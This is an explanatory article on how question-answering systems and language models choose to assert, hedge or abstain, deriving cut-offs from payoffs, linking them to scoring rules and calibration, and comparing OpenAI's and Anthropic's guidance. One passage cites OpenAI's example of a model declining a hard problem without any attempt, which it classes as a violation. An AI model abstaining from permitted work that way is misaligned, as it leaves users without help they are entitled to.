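# Assert, hedge or abstain: choosing response thresholds from calibrated probabilities

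## What is a response policy with assert, hedge and abstain bands?

A response policy is a rule that a question-answering system uses to choose how to reply, given an estimate of how likely its best answer is to be right. Under the policies described here, the system can assert the answer by stating it plainly, hedge by giving it with an expressed doubt, or abstain by giving no answer. The idea dates from the 1950s, but interest in such policies now centres on language models, which produce fluent answers whether or not those answers are correct.

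Suppose a system is asked, "In what year did the Simplon Tunnel, the railway tunnel between Switzerland and Italy, open?" Its best candidate is 1906, and its policy is to assert at a probability of 0.90 or higher and abstain below 0.50.

| Estimated probability that "1906" is correct | Mode | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Assert | "It opened in 1906." |
| 0.70 | Hedge | "I think it opened in 1906, but I'm not certain." |
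| 0.30 | Abstain | "I don't know what year it opened." |

The candidate is the same in every row, and only the estimate differs. The candidate, 1906, is correct, so the system withholds a right answer in the bottom row, as it is designed to do when the estimate is that low. If the estimate of 0.30 is accurate, then across many such questions the policy withholds three right answers for every seven wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what right and wrong answers are worth to the person asking.

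### Confidence, cut-offs and coverage

Confidence, written *p*, is the system's estimated probability that a particular candidate answer is correct. It is not the probability that the question has an answer or that the topic is familiar. Each candidate has its own *p*, so "1905" and "1906" can have different values. "Between 1900 and 1910" has a higher *p* than "1906" because it is correct whenever "1906" is and in some other cases too.

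A system that is unsure of a precise claim can sometimes make a vaguer one instead of hedging. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a user asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age. OpenAI approves of "over 100" and of a range from 100 to 150, but marks a flat "127" as a violation.

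The probability *p* also applies only to answers that can be factually right or wrong. It has no clear meaning when someone asks for an opinion, so OpenAI wants its models to present opinions as subjective rather than uncertain.

The policy chooses a mode by comparing the system's confidence, *p*, with a lower cut-off, *L*, and an upper cut-off, *U*. The system abstains when *p* is below *L*, asserts when *p* is at or above *U*, and hedges otherwise. A band is the range of confidence that goes with one mode, so in the tunnel example the hedge band runs from 0.50 to 0.90. If *L* and *U* are equal, there is no hedge band and the system can only assert or abstain.

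Coverage and the selective error rate measure how such a policy performs over many questions. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. For example, a system might have confidence 0.95 on 600 questions, 0.70 on 250 and 0.30 on 150. If these estimates are accurate, it asserts 600 answers, of which 30 are wrong, hedges 250, of which 75 are wrong, and abstains on the other 150. If hedged answers count as answers, coverage is 85% and the selective error rate is about 12%. If only assertions count, coverage is 60% and the selective error rate is 5%. The system behaves the same way in both cases, so a coverage figure means little unless its author states whether it includes hedged answers. By comparison, a system that asserted all 1,000 candidate answers would get 210 wrong.

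### The estimate and the rule

A system of this kind has one part that produces the estimate, *p*, and a rule that compares *p* with the cut-offs to determine whether the system asserts, hedges or abstains.

The split has a standard form in machine learning. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to make a prediction and describes each as a predictor combined with a rejector. The combined model returns the predictor's output if the rejector accepts it and an empty symbol if not. Often, the rejector derives a confidence score from the predictor and compares it with a threshold. This kind of rejector is easy to add to an existing predictor, but the quality of its rejections depends heavily on the quality of the score.

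Hendrickx and colleagues describe two other arrangements. A fully separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor, typically screening out those unlike anything in the training data. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, which has "no prediction" as one of its possible outputs. Integration lets training tune both parts towards the same task, but an observer can no longer tell their effects apart. A language model that itself determines when to output "I don't know" is close to the integrated case. An external gate, which is a component outside the model that uses a confidence score to select the mode, is close to the separate case.

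The estimate and the rule should be kept separate because they can fail separately and need different repairs. Data can show that an estimate is wrong. If a system attaches 0.95 to answers that are right only two times in three, cut-offs chosen on the assumption that 0.95 means 0.95 will let through far more errors than their designer intended. An estimate without this fault is calibrated, meaning that of the answers given confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. The rule is a choice about which risks to accept, so data cannot show it to be false, though it can suit its users badly. Even with perfect estimates, a cut-off that works for a pub quiz app would be reckless in a service that gives out drug doses. That problem can be fixed by changing the cut-off, without retraining anything.

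For language models, the estimate is the harder part to get. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) lists three families of methods. Researchers can prompt the model to state its confidence. They can sample many answers to the same question and measure how well the answers agree. They can also train the model, or a small add-on that reads its internal states, to predict whether the model will be correct. Training generally gives better estimates than prompting alone.

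Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked how often the model was right. In other domains, it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option, so a model that would pick the same wrong date every time could get a high confidence score. These models made their predictions before answering, so they estimated the probability that they would answer correctly, not the probability that a particular candidate was correct. The same problem may still affect estimates of *p*, which could measure consistency instead of correctness.

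### Abstaining is not refusing

A system may also decline to answer because the request is dangerous. This can look like abstaining, but it doesn't depend on confidence. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to its instructions for making a nerve agent being correct should still withhold them. Raising or lowering *L* would not help, because the danger comes from the instructions being correct.

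The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec separates a model's own errors from harmful requests. "Execution errors" are cases where the model understands the task but gets it wrong, such as by giving an incorrect medication dosage, and the remedies OpenAI named include expressing uncertainty. "Harmful instructions" are cases where doing what the user asks would itself cause harm, and the remedy is refusal or a safer partial answer. OpenAI changed the list of risks when it rewrote the document in October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new categories are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Mowshowitz regrets that the model's mistakes now share a category with its misaligned goals. But the new list still separates a model's own errors from other people's harmful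 requests, which is the distinction that matters for response policies.

If an evaluator counts safety refusals as abstentions, coverage drops for reasons unrelated to the system's knowledge. Someone may then try to fix the drop by lowering *L*, which would produce more wrong answers without reducing the number of refusals.

### Origins

The first version of this policy had assert and abstain bands but no hedge band. C. K. Chow described it in 1957, in work on machines that read printed characters. The machine could name the character or, when no reading was probable enough, reject it and leave it to a person. Engineers now call this the reject option. In 1970 Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Hendrickx and colleagues credit that paper and one by Martin Hellman from the same year as the early studies of the subject.

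Three-way decisions, a framework that the computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed from about 2009, introduced a middle action. The framework grew out of rough set theory, a mathematics of imprecise categories, and uses two probability thresholds to decide whether an object belongs to a class. The decision-maker accepts that it does above the higher threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and defers in between. A doctor, for example, can treat a disease, rule it out or order another test. Assert, hedge and abstain are similar, but the non-committal action is in a different band. In Yao's scheme it is in the middle, and the bottom band is a verdict that the object is not in the class. In question answering, a low *p* for "1906" gives the system no better year to offer, so it abstains in the bottom band and gives an answer with a warning in the middle one.

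Certainty-based marking, which Tony Gardner-Medwin developed for medical students at University College London, is a closer parallel. Students attach a certainty level to each answer, and a higher level earns more marks if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. The same student estimates the chance of being right and applies the rule that the marking scheme implies for choosing a level.

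### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 ranks the five outcomes that asserting, hedging and abstaining can produce. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

In the same section, OpenAI suggests "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "I was unable to solve" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think", "I believe" or "It might be" when it has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. The model should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. The section gives no numerical cut-offs.

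A system can also have a leading guess whose *p* falls below a given threshold. Suppose it puts 0.30 on 1906 and 0.01 on each of seventy other years. Its leading guess is clearly 1906, so OpenAI's wording points towards "I think it was 1906", but a policy with *L* at 0.50 points towards abstaining. OpenAI's wording depends on how a candidate compares with its rivals, while the policy depends on how likely the candidate is to be right. These criteria differ most on questions with many possible answers.

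OpenAI's worked examples show the ranking in use. One concerns MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a standard procedure computes from a text. A model can hardly produce a hash it has not memorised. The hash of "hello" is all over the web, so stating it plainly is fine. Introducing it with "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault because the doubt is needless. For the hash of "gremlin", the approved reply is to admit uncertainty and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash after "I believe" is a violation, and giving it without the qualifier is a worse one.

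A model should try to answer before it abstains. For a hard competition math problem, OpenAI treats "I was unable to solve the problem" as a minor fault if the model has made several real attempts, but it treats "This question is too hard for me", with no attempt, as a violation. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web instead of reciting an old census figure. Whether to assert, hedge or abstain should therefore depend on the model's confidence after it has reasoned and looked things up.

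The ranking and the phrases are safest to cite as OpenAI's position of October 2025, because the Model Spec has changed since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for older models. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That summary does not mention the ranking, but Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the preference may well survive in substance. The ranking and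 the phrases are also aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should be open about how confident it is, and that confidence should match its real chance of being right. This requirement does not rank outcomes or set a point at which Claude should abstain, so a model could meet it while answering every question, provided it expressed the right amount of doubt in each answer. Mowshowitz sees a similar but broader contrast between OpenAI's principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The two texts are complementary for a response policy because Anthropic's requirement applies to the confidence estimate and how the system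 expresses it, while OpenAI's ranking applies to the rule for choosing whether to assert, hedge or abstain.

Even together they do not determine the cut-offs, because a ranking of outcomes does not specify how much better one is than the next. For example, a plain right answer could score 1, a hedged right answer 0.5, silence 0 and a plain wrong answer −1. If a hedged wrong answer scores −0.1, hedging at confidence 0.30 averages 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is better than silence. If it scores −0.5, the same hedge averages −0.20, which is worse than silence. Both sets of scores fit OpenAI's ranking, but they lead to opposite replies to the question about the tunnel.

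## How do the costs of errors fix the two cut-offs?

Setting the cut-offs requires a number for each outcome, not just a ranking. Suppose that an assertion earns *a* if it is right and loses *b* if it is wrong, that a hedged answer earns *c* if right and loses *d* if wrong, and that abstaining earns 0, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are all positive. Hedging makes a right answer less useful and a wrong one less harmful, so *c* is smaller than *a* and *d* is smaller than *b*. The payoffs can be in marks, money or minutes of a user's time, as long as all four use the same unit. The best mode is the one with the highest expected payoff. The derivation assumes that confidence is calibrated.

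### Asserting or abstaining

Take hedging away for a moment. An assertion is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it earns *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. Abstaining earns 0. Asserting is therefore better when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

If a right assertion earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4, the cut-off is 4/5, or 0.80. This is easier to see in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Because an error loses four times as much as a success earns, the system needs odds of at least 4 to 1, or a probability of at least 0.80, to break even.

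This is Chow's rule, the optimum rejection rule from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Later papers usually state it in terms of costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) relates the threshold to a ratio: the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of being right. If rejecting costs 0, being right costs −*a* and an error costs *b*, the ratio is *a* / (*a* + *b*). This is the largest chance of error the system should tolerate, and subtracting it from 1 gives the cut-off above.

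*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler scale, on which a right answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount below one half. The classifier should answer only if its most probable candidate has a probability above 1 minus the rejection cost. In the paper's example the rejection cost is 0.2, so the cut-off is again 0.80. This is the same problem as the one with payoffs of 1 and −4, because the two scales differ only in their zero point and unit.

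They also notice that the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off *p* falls. Once *p* is above 0.80, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. So they train classifiers to learn only the side, without estimating a probability. The drawback is that the rejection cost is built into the training, so changing it requires training a new classifier.

### Adding the hedge

Hedging introduces two comparisons. A hedged answer earns *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and it beats abstaining when that is above 0. This gives the lower cut-off by the same algebra as before:

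*L* = *d* / (*c* + *d*).

An assertion beats a hedged answer when *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* − (1 − *p*)*d*. Collecting the terms in *p* on one side and those in 1 − *p* on the other gives *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*b* − *d*). Here *a* − *c* is what the system gains by dropping the warning from a right answer, and *b* − *d* is the extra it loses by dropping the warning from a wrong one. Solving for *p* gives the upper cut-off:

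*U* = (*b* − *d*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)).

Both cut-offs have the form of Chow's rule. Moving from abstaining to hedging, or from hedging to asserting, is worthwhile when *p* exceeds L / (L + G), where L is the extra loss if the answer is wrong and G is the extra gain if it is right.

For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 as before, a hedged answer might earn 0.6 if right and lose 0.9 if wrong. Then *L* is 0.9/1.5 = 0.60 and *U* is 3.1/3.5, or about 0.886.

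| Confidence | Assert | Hedge | Abstain | Best mode | Best mode without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.15 | 0 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | Hedge | Abstain |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 | Hedge | Assert |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0 | Assert | Assert |

The two middle rows show that a system that can hedge answers more questions but makes fewer plain assertions. It hedges when its confidence is between 0.60 and 0.80, where it would otherwise have abstained, and between 0.80 and 0.886, where it would otherwise have made a plain assertion. If confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, adding the hedge would raise the average payoff per question from 0.10 to about 0.14.

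A hedge band doesn't always exist. It needs *L* to be below *U*, and in odds this means that *d*/*c* must be smaller than (*b* − *d*)/(*a* − *c*). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves a simpler condition:

*d*/*c* < *b*/*a*.

A hedged answer must risk less per unit of gain than an assertion does. In the example, the hedged answer risks 1.5 per unit and the assertion risks 4, so the condition holds.

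Whenever there is a hedge band, the cut-off from Chow's rule falls inside it. Adding the numerators and the denominators of *d*/*c* and (*b* − *d*)/(*a* − *c*) gives the odds for Chow's cut-off, *b*/*a*, and a fraction formed this way always lies between the original two. In the example, the odds are 1.5 for *L*, 4 for Chow's cut-off and 7.75 for *U*.

Suppose hedged answers are less useful than the designer thought and earn only 0.2 when right, with the other payoffs unchanged. Then *d*/*c* is 4.5, which is above 4. The formulas give an *L* of 0.818 and a *U* of 0.795. Since *L* is above *U*, hedging is not the best choice at any confidence, and the system should go back to two modes, asserting and abstaining, with a cut-off of 0.80. The actual values of *c* and *d* depend on what readers do with a hedged answer.

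Raising the cost of errors raises both cut-offs. If every error costs five times as much, *b* is 20 and *d* is 4.5, and the cut-offs become 0.882 and 0.975. An answer at 0.88, which previously fell just short of being asserted, is now withheld. Each cut-off is five times its previous value in odds, but the hedge band shrinks from 29 percentage points to 9 because a large change in odds near 1 is a small change in probability.

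### Three straight lines

The expected payoff of each mode is a straight line when plotted against *p*. In the example, the line for abstaining is flat at 0, the line for hedging rises from −0.9 at *p* = 0 to 0.6 at *p* = 1, and the line for asserting rises from −4 to 1. The best policy is to choose the mode whose line is highest at each *p* (the upper envelope of the three lines). That means abstaining up to 0.60, hedging from 0.60 to 0.886, and asserting above 0.886.

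Each mode gets at most one unbroken band because, going from left to right in the picture, once a steeper line rises above a flatter one, it stays above it. The slopes are 0 for abstaining, 1.5 for hedging and 5 for asserting, so the order is always abstain, hedge, assert. The system could not, for example, hedge at 0.3, abstain at 0.5 and hedge again at 0.7. There is a hedge band only if the hedge line passes above the point where the lines for asserting and abstaining cross, at a probability of 0.80. With *c* at 0.6, it passes 0.30 above that point. With *c* at 0.2, it passes 0.02 below, so hedging is never the best choice.

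In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz drew the two-line version of this graph for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. One line showed the expected utility of acting and the other that of doing nothing, and the program's threshold was the probability at which they crossed. Depending on the probability and on the expected costs and benefits, LookOut waited, opened the calendar or took the middle option of asking the user.

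### The general formulas

Yiyu Yao's three-way decisions start from six losses instead of four payoffs, because the decision-maker may lose something by rejecting as well. In the notation of Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, the letters P, B and N stand for accepting, deferring and rejecting. A second letter gives the truth, P if the object belongs to the class and N if it doesn't. So λ_PN is the loss from accepting an object that doesn't belong. The two thresholds are

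α = (λ_PN − λ_BN) / ((λ_PN − λ_BN) + (λ_BP − λ_PP))

β = (λ_BN − λ_NN) / ((λ_BN − λ_NN) + (λ_NP − λ_BP)).

To apply them to question answering, let "belongs to the class" mean "the candidate answer is correct", and treat accepting, deferring and rejecting as asserting, hedging and abstaining. A gain is a negative loss, so λ_PP is −*a*, λ_BP is −*c*, λ_PN is *b*, λ_BN is *d*, and both losses from abstaining are 0. With these values, α equals *U* and β equals *L*. Liu and colleagues also derive a third threshold, γ, for choosing only between accepting and rejecting. Here γ equals Chow's *b* / (*a* + *b*). They use the same argument about fractions to prove that γ lies between β and α whenever β is below α.

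Four payoffs, with abstaining set to 0, give the same cut-offs as six losses. The formulas use only differences between losses in the same state of the world, so each payoff can be measured relative to what abstaining would have earned in that state. This holds even though abstaining can have real effects, such as annoying a user by withholding a right answer or preventing harm by withholding a wrong one.

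In one of the invented oilfields in Liu and colleagues' case study, investing earns 6 million dollars if there is oil and loses 4 million if there is none. Deferring earns nothing if there is oil and 7 million if there is none, since the money can go to another project. Declining loses 5 million in missed opportunity if there is oil and earns 15 million elsewhere if there is none. Compared with declining, investing therefore gains 11 million or loses 19 million, and deferring gains 5 million or loses 8 million. With *a* = 11, *b* = 19, *c* = 5 and *d* = 8, the cut-offs are 0.615 and 0.647, which match the paper's. The hedge band is only three percentage points wide because 8/5 is only slightly smaller than 19/11.

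An extreme choice of losses can remove a band altogether. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a robot controller for which refusing is never the best response when an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, because asking a question has a lower loss in both cases.

### A marking scheme with the same arithmetic

Certainty-based marking, the scheme from University College London, applies this arithmetic to students' answers. In Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking*, a right answer at the lowest of three confidence levels earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses nothing. The marks are 2 for right and −2 for wrong at the middle level, and 3 and −6 at the highest. A blank scores 0.

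Moving from the lowest to the middle level adds 1 mark to a right answer and takes 2 from a wrong one, so it raises the expected mark when the probability of being right is above 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. Moving from the middle to the highest level adds 1 and takes 4, so the probability must be above 4/5, or 0.80. Leaving a blank never raises the expected mark, because an answer at the lowest level loses nothing if wrong and may earn a mark. In the earlier formula, *d* is 0 for that answer, so *L* is 0 and the abstain band disappears. A teacher who wants students to admit ignorance would have to deduct marks for low-confidence errors.

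The scheme suits true-or-false questions, which were the college's main use for it. A student's preferred answer to one can't have a probability below 0.50, and the three levels divide the range from 0.50 to 1 fairly evenly. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin also tried penalties of 1 and 4 at the upper two levels, which put the cut-offs at 0.50 and 0.75. But across more than 10,000 answers, inexperienced users' instinctive choices seemed to fit the original penalties better.

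Students seem able to follow such cut-offs without calculating them. According to Gardner-Medwin, they rarely talked about explicit probabilities, yet for most of them the share of right answers at each level fell in the range that the marks imply. They were more cautious in exams than in practice. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with at least 250 questions and more than 300 students. Those students had more help than most forecasters get, because they had practised and had received feedback on their accuracy at each level.

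Older exams used a cruder penalty called *negative marking*. A question with *n* options earns 1 mark for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong answer, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. Under Chow's rule, the cut-off is exactly 1/*n*. The most probable option always has a probability of at least 1/*n*, so a candidate with calibrated confidence can never expect to gain by leaving a blank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports a test of 31 language models under both this scheme and certainty-based marking. Under negative marking, the strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while the weaker Command-R+ often did. Rarely abstaining was the better policy with these marks, so it shouldn't count as evidence of overconfidence.

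### Why a ranking is not enough

In this notation, OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes amounts to *a* > *c* > 0 and *b* > *d* > 0. Any cut-offs *L* and *U*, with *L* below *U*, are compatible with this ranking. If *a* is 1, *c* is 0.5, *d* is half the odds for *L*, and *b* is *d* plus half the odds for *U*, the values satisfy the ranking and produce those cut-offs.

The cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.90 in the Simplon Tunnel example follow from *b* = 5 and *d* = 0.5. Cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.20, which would make a system reckless, follow from a *b* of about 0.18 and a *d* of about 0.06. Cut-offs of 0.98 and 0.99, which would make it very timid, follow from *b* = 74 and *d* = 24.5.

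The ranking doesn't guarantee a hedge band either. Gardner-Medwin discusses a rival marking scheme in which right answers earn 1, 2 or 3 according to confidence and wrong ones lose 1, 2 or 3. This scheme orders the outcomes as one would want, but the risk per unit of gain is the same at every level, so the expected-score lines all cross at a probability of 0.50. Above that point the highest level is always best, and below it a blank is. Students who chose the lower levels when unsure, perhaps on a teacher's advice, would score worse than students who were merely brash. A designer who scored OpenAI's five outcomes as +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 would make the same mistake, and a system that maximised those scores would have no reason to hedge.

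### What if nobody knows the payoffs?

Guan and colleagues object that methods of this kind depend on costs that are usually unknown in practice. This objection is serious because no one can say how much a wrong date for a tunnel harms a stranger, and the four payoffs in the running example are made up.

Guan and colleagues propose an alternative for sorting cases into two classes that doesn't require the designer to specify the costs of errors. The designer instead limits the share of each class that the classifier may reject, and an algorithm searches for two thresholds that respect both limits while separating the classes as well as possible. But choosing the limits still involves a judgement about costs, which is harder to see in this form. In their experiments, they set a stricter limit for the class in which errors were more costly.

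Only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter. The lower cut-off depends on *d*/*c* and the upper on (*b* − *d*)/(*a* − *c*), so multiplying all four payoffs by ten changes neither. A designer can also find the cut-offs without naming any payoff. The designer asks the person responsible for a service whether they would prefer a hedged answer or none at a confidence of 0.50, then at 0.60 and 0.70. *L* is the confidence at which they have no preference. The designer can find *U* by asking the same questions about hedged and plain answers.

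Medicine has set thresholds this way since the 1970s. *How do physicians decide to treat* defines the threshold probability as the point at which a physician is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, the threshold should be low for a disease like malaria, which can kill quickly, and close to certainty for a treatment as toxic as chemotherapy. Doctors also have a middle option, ordering a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed that an available test splits the treatment threshold into two, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* recounts. The hedge splits Chow's cut-off in the same way, although a hedge, unlike a test, adds no new information.

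*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on the best way to determine the treatment threshold, despite several attempts. The threshold also varies with how ill the patient is and with how much weight individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits. So asking people for their point of indifference will probably produce a range of answers. Some of that range reflects disagreement about values, which better measurement would not remove. Derner accordingly treats the losses in the robot controller as a statement of preference instead of an estimate.

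A slightly wrong cut-off lowers the average payoff only a little. It affects only the cases between the right cut-off and the wrong one, where the two modes are nearly equal in value. Suppose the designer in the running example sets *L* at 0.65 when it should be 0.60. The system then abstains on answers with confidence between those figures, losing at most 0.075 on any of them and almost nothing near 0.60. If confidence is spread evenly, one question in twenty falls in the gap, and the average loss over all questions is about 0.002, against an average payoff of 0.143. For an equal mistake in *U*, the average loss is about 0.004. Under the same even spread, doubling the mistake quadruples the loss, because twice as many cases are affected and the average loss per affected case also doubles.

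By the same arithmetic, a large mistake in estimating the cost of errors lowers the average score considerably. Suppose errors cost five times as much as the designer believed, but the system still uses cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.886. If confidence is spread evenly, the system loses 0.23 per question on average, whereas the right cut-offs would have earned 0.04 and never answering would have earned 0. So a designer doesn't need to worry about choosing between 0.60 and 0.65, but does need to know whether a wrong answer would embarrass someone or injure them.

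### The link to proper scoring rules

The payoffs also define a way to grade the confidence estimates. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known. It is proper if people can expect the lowest penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. The distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false) is not a proper penalty, because someone who believes 0.70 does best by stating 1.

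*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a way to compare forecasters that includes both proper scoring rules and simple two-way decisions as special cases. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains the connection by reducing every two-way decision to a cut-off and a stake. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worse by 2 than leaving it at home, and leaving it at home on a wet day is worse by 3 than carrying it. The stake is the sum, 5, and the cut-off is 2/5, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 0.40. For the choice between asserting and abstaining, the stake is *a* + *b* and the cut-off is Chow's.

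A three-mode policy is the sum of two such decisions. One has its cut-off at *L* and a stake of *c* + *d*, and the other has its cut-off at *U* and a stake of (*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*). In the running example, the stakes are 1.5 at the 0.60 cut-off and 3.5 at the 0.886 cut-off. A wrong assertion is an error in both decisions, so its cost is 0.60 × 1.5 + 0.886 × 3.5 = 4, the original value of *b*.

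Schervish's theorem, in Levinstein's presentation, extends the sum to every possible cut-off. Let *m*(*q*) be the weight on decisions with a cut-off of *q*, which combines how likely such a decision is with how much is at stake in it. For a stated confidence of *x*, the penalties are

if the answer is right: ∫ (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q*, from *x* to 1

if the answer is wrong: ∫ *q* *m*(*q*) d*q*, from 0 to *x*.

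The first adds up the decisions where *x* was too low to act on a truth, and the second those where *x* was high enough to act on a falsehood. Any non-negative weights give a proper scoring rule, and weights that are positive almost everywhere give a strictly proper one. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule arises in this way. Up to a constant factor, equal weights give the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. The logarithmic score uses weights that grow towards 0 and 1.

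A policy with fixed payoffs puts all its weight on the two cut-offs, so it gives a scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper. In the running example, a system that reports 0.61 when the true figure is 0.85 loses nothing, because it hedges either way. If it reports 0.90, it asserts when it should have hedged, and its expected payoff falls. For a system with one set of users and fixed payoffs, only accuracy near the two cut-offs matters. A developer whose customers have different payoffs doesn't know in advance where the cut-offs will be, and needs estimates that are accurate across the whole range where they might fall.

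If customers' cut-offs all lie between 0.60 and 0.98, a developer would learn more from a score that puts its weight in that range than from the Brier score, which gives as much weight to cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.10 as to those between 0.90 and 0.95.

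## Why must the probabilities be calibrated, and how is that done?

The cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.886 in the running example are meant for calibrated probabilities, where answers given a confidence of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Suppose a system reports 0.90 for answers that are right only 75% of the time. It asserts them, because 0.90 is above the upper cut-off, and expects an average payoff of 0.50. The actual average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Hedging the same answers would have earned 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the system does almost half a point worse per answer by asserting, even though its payoffs and cut-offs are correct.

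Underconfidence also lowers the score. A system that reports 0.80 for answers that are right 95% of the time hedges them and earns 0.525 per answer on average, when asserting them would have earned 0.75.

The table extends the example to 1,000 invented answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

| Reported confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Mode chosen | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
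| 0.55 | 200 | 84 | 0.42 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 0.70 | 200 | 112 | 0.56 | Hedge | Abstain |
| 0.80 | 200 | 132 | 0.66 | Hedge | Hedge |
| 0.90 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | Assert | Hedge |
| 0.98 | 200 | 184 | 0.92 | Assert | Assert |

Acting on the reported confidence gives an average score of 0.076 per question, compared with 0.183 for choosing the best mode in each row. Anyone who took the reported confidence at face value would wrongly expect to score 0.37.

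Calibration removes both faults. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) states a theorem that if predictions are calibrated, no other way of turning them into actions does better on average than treating them as the true probabilities. This guarantee applies to averages over many questions, not to any particular answer.

### Could a good ranking do the job?

A designer could do without calibrated probabilities by keeping the reported scores in the table and moving the cut-offs, to hedge from 0.80 and assert from 0.98. That gives the best mode in every row and earns the full 0.183. It needs only a good ranking, in which higher scores go with more accurate answers. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, who train classifiers to learn only which side of the cut-off a case falls on, support this approach with Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited information should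 not solve a more general problem on the way to the one they have.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.71. Correcting them to match the share of answers that are right would not change this, because the rows would stay in the same order.

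The objection is correct for one set of payoffs and one population of questions, but a difficulty arises when either changes. If the penalty for every error is five times as large, the cut-offs become 0.882 and 0.975. A designer with calibrated probabilities can calculate these figures directly, while one with raw scores has to search the marked answers again. Repeating that search for every possible ratio of payoffs would give the share of correct answers at every score, which is a calibration map.

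The accuracy behind a raw score can also vary by type of question. A reported 0.90 might mean 75% right on history and 95% right on arithmetic, so no single cut-off on the raw score suits both. With four types of question and five customers who have different payoffs, the designer would have to tune twenty pairs of cut-offs on raw scores. Calibration reduces this to four maps, one for each type, and five pairs of cut-offs calculated from the payoffs. A single map for all types would not work, because it would average history and arithmetic together.

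A calibrated cut-off is also easier to discuss. An upper cut-off of 0.886 means odds of 7.75 to 1, so the person responsible for a service can judge whether it is too cautious or too risky. They couldn't sensibly judge a raw score of 0.93, because uncalibrated scores don't translate directly into odds.

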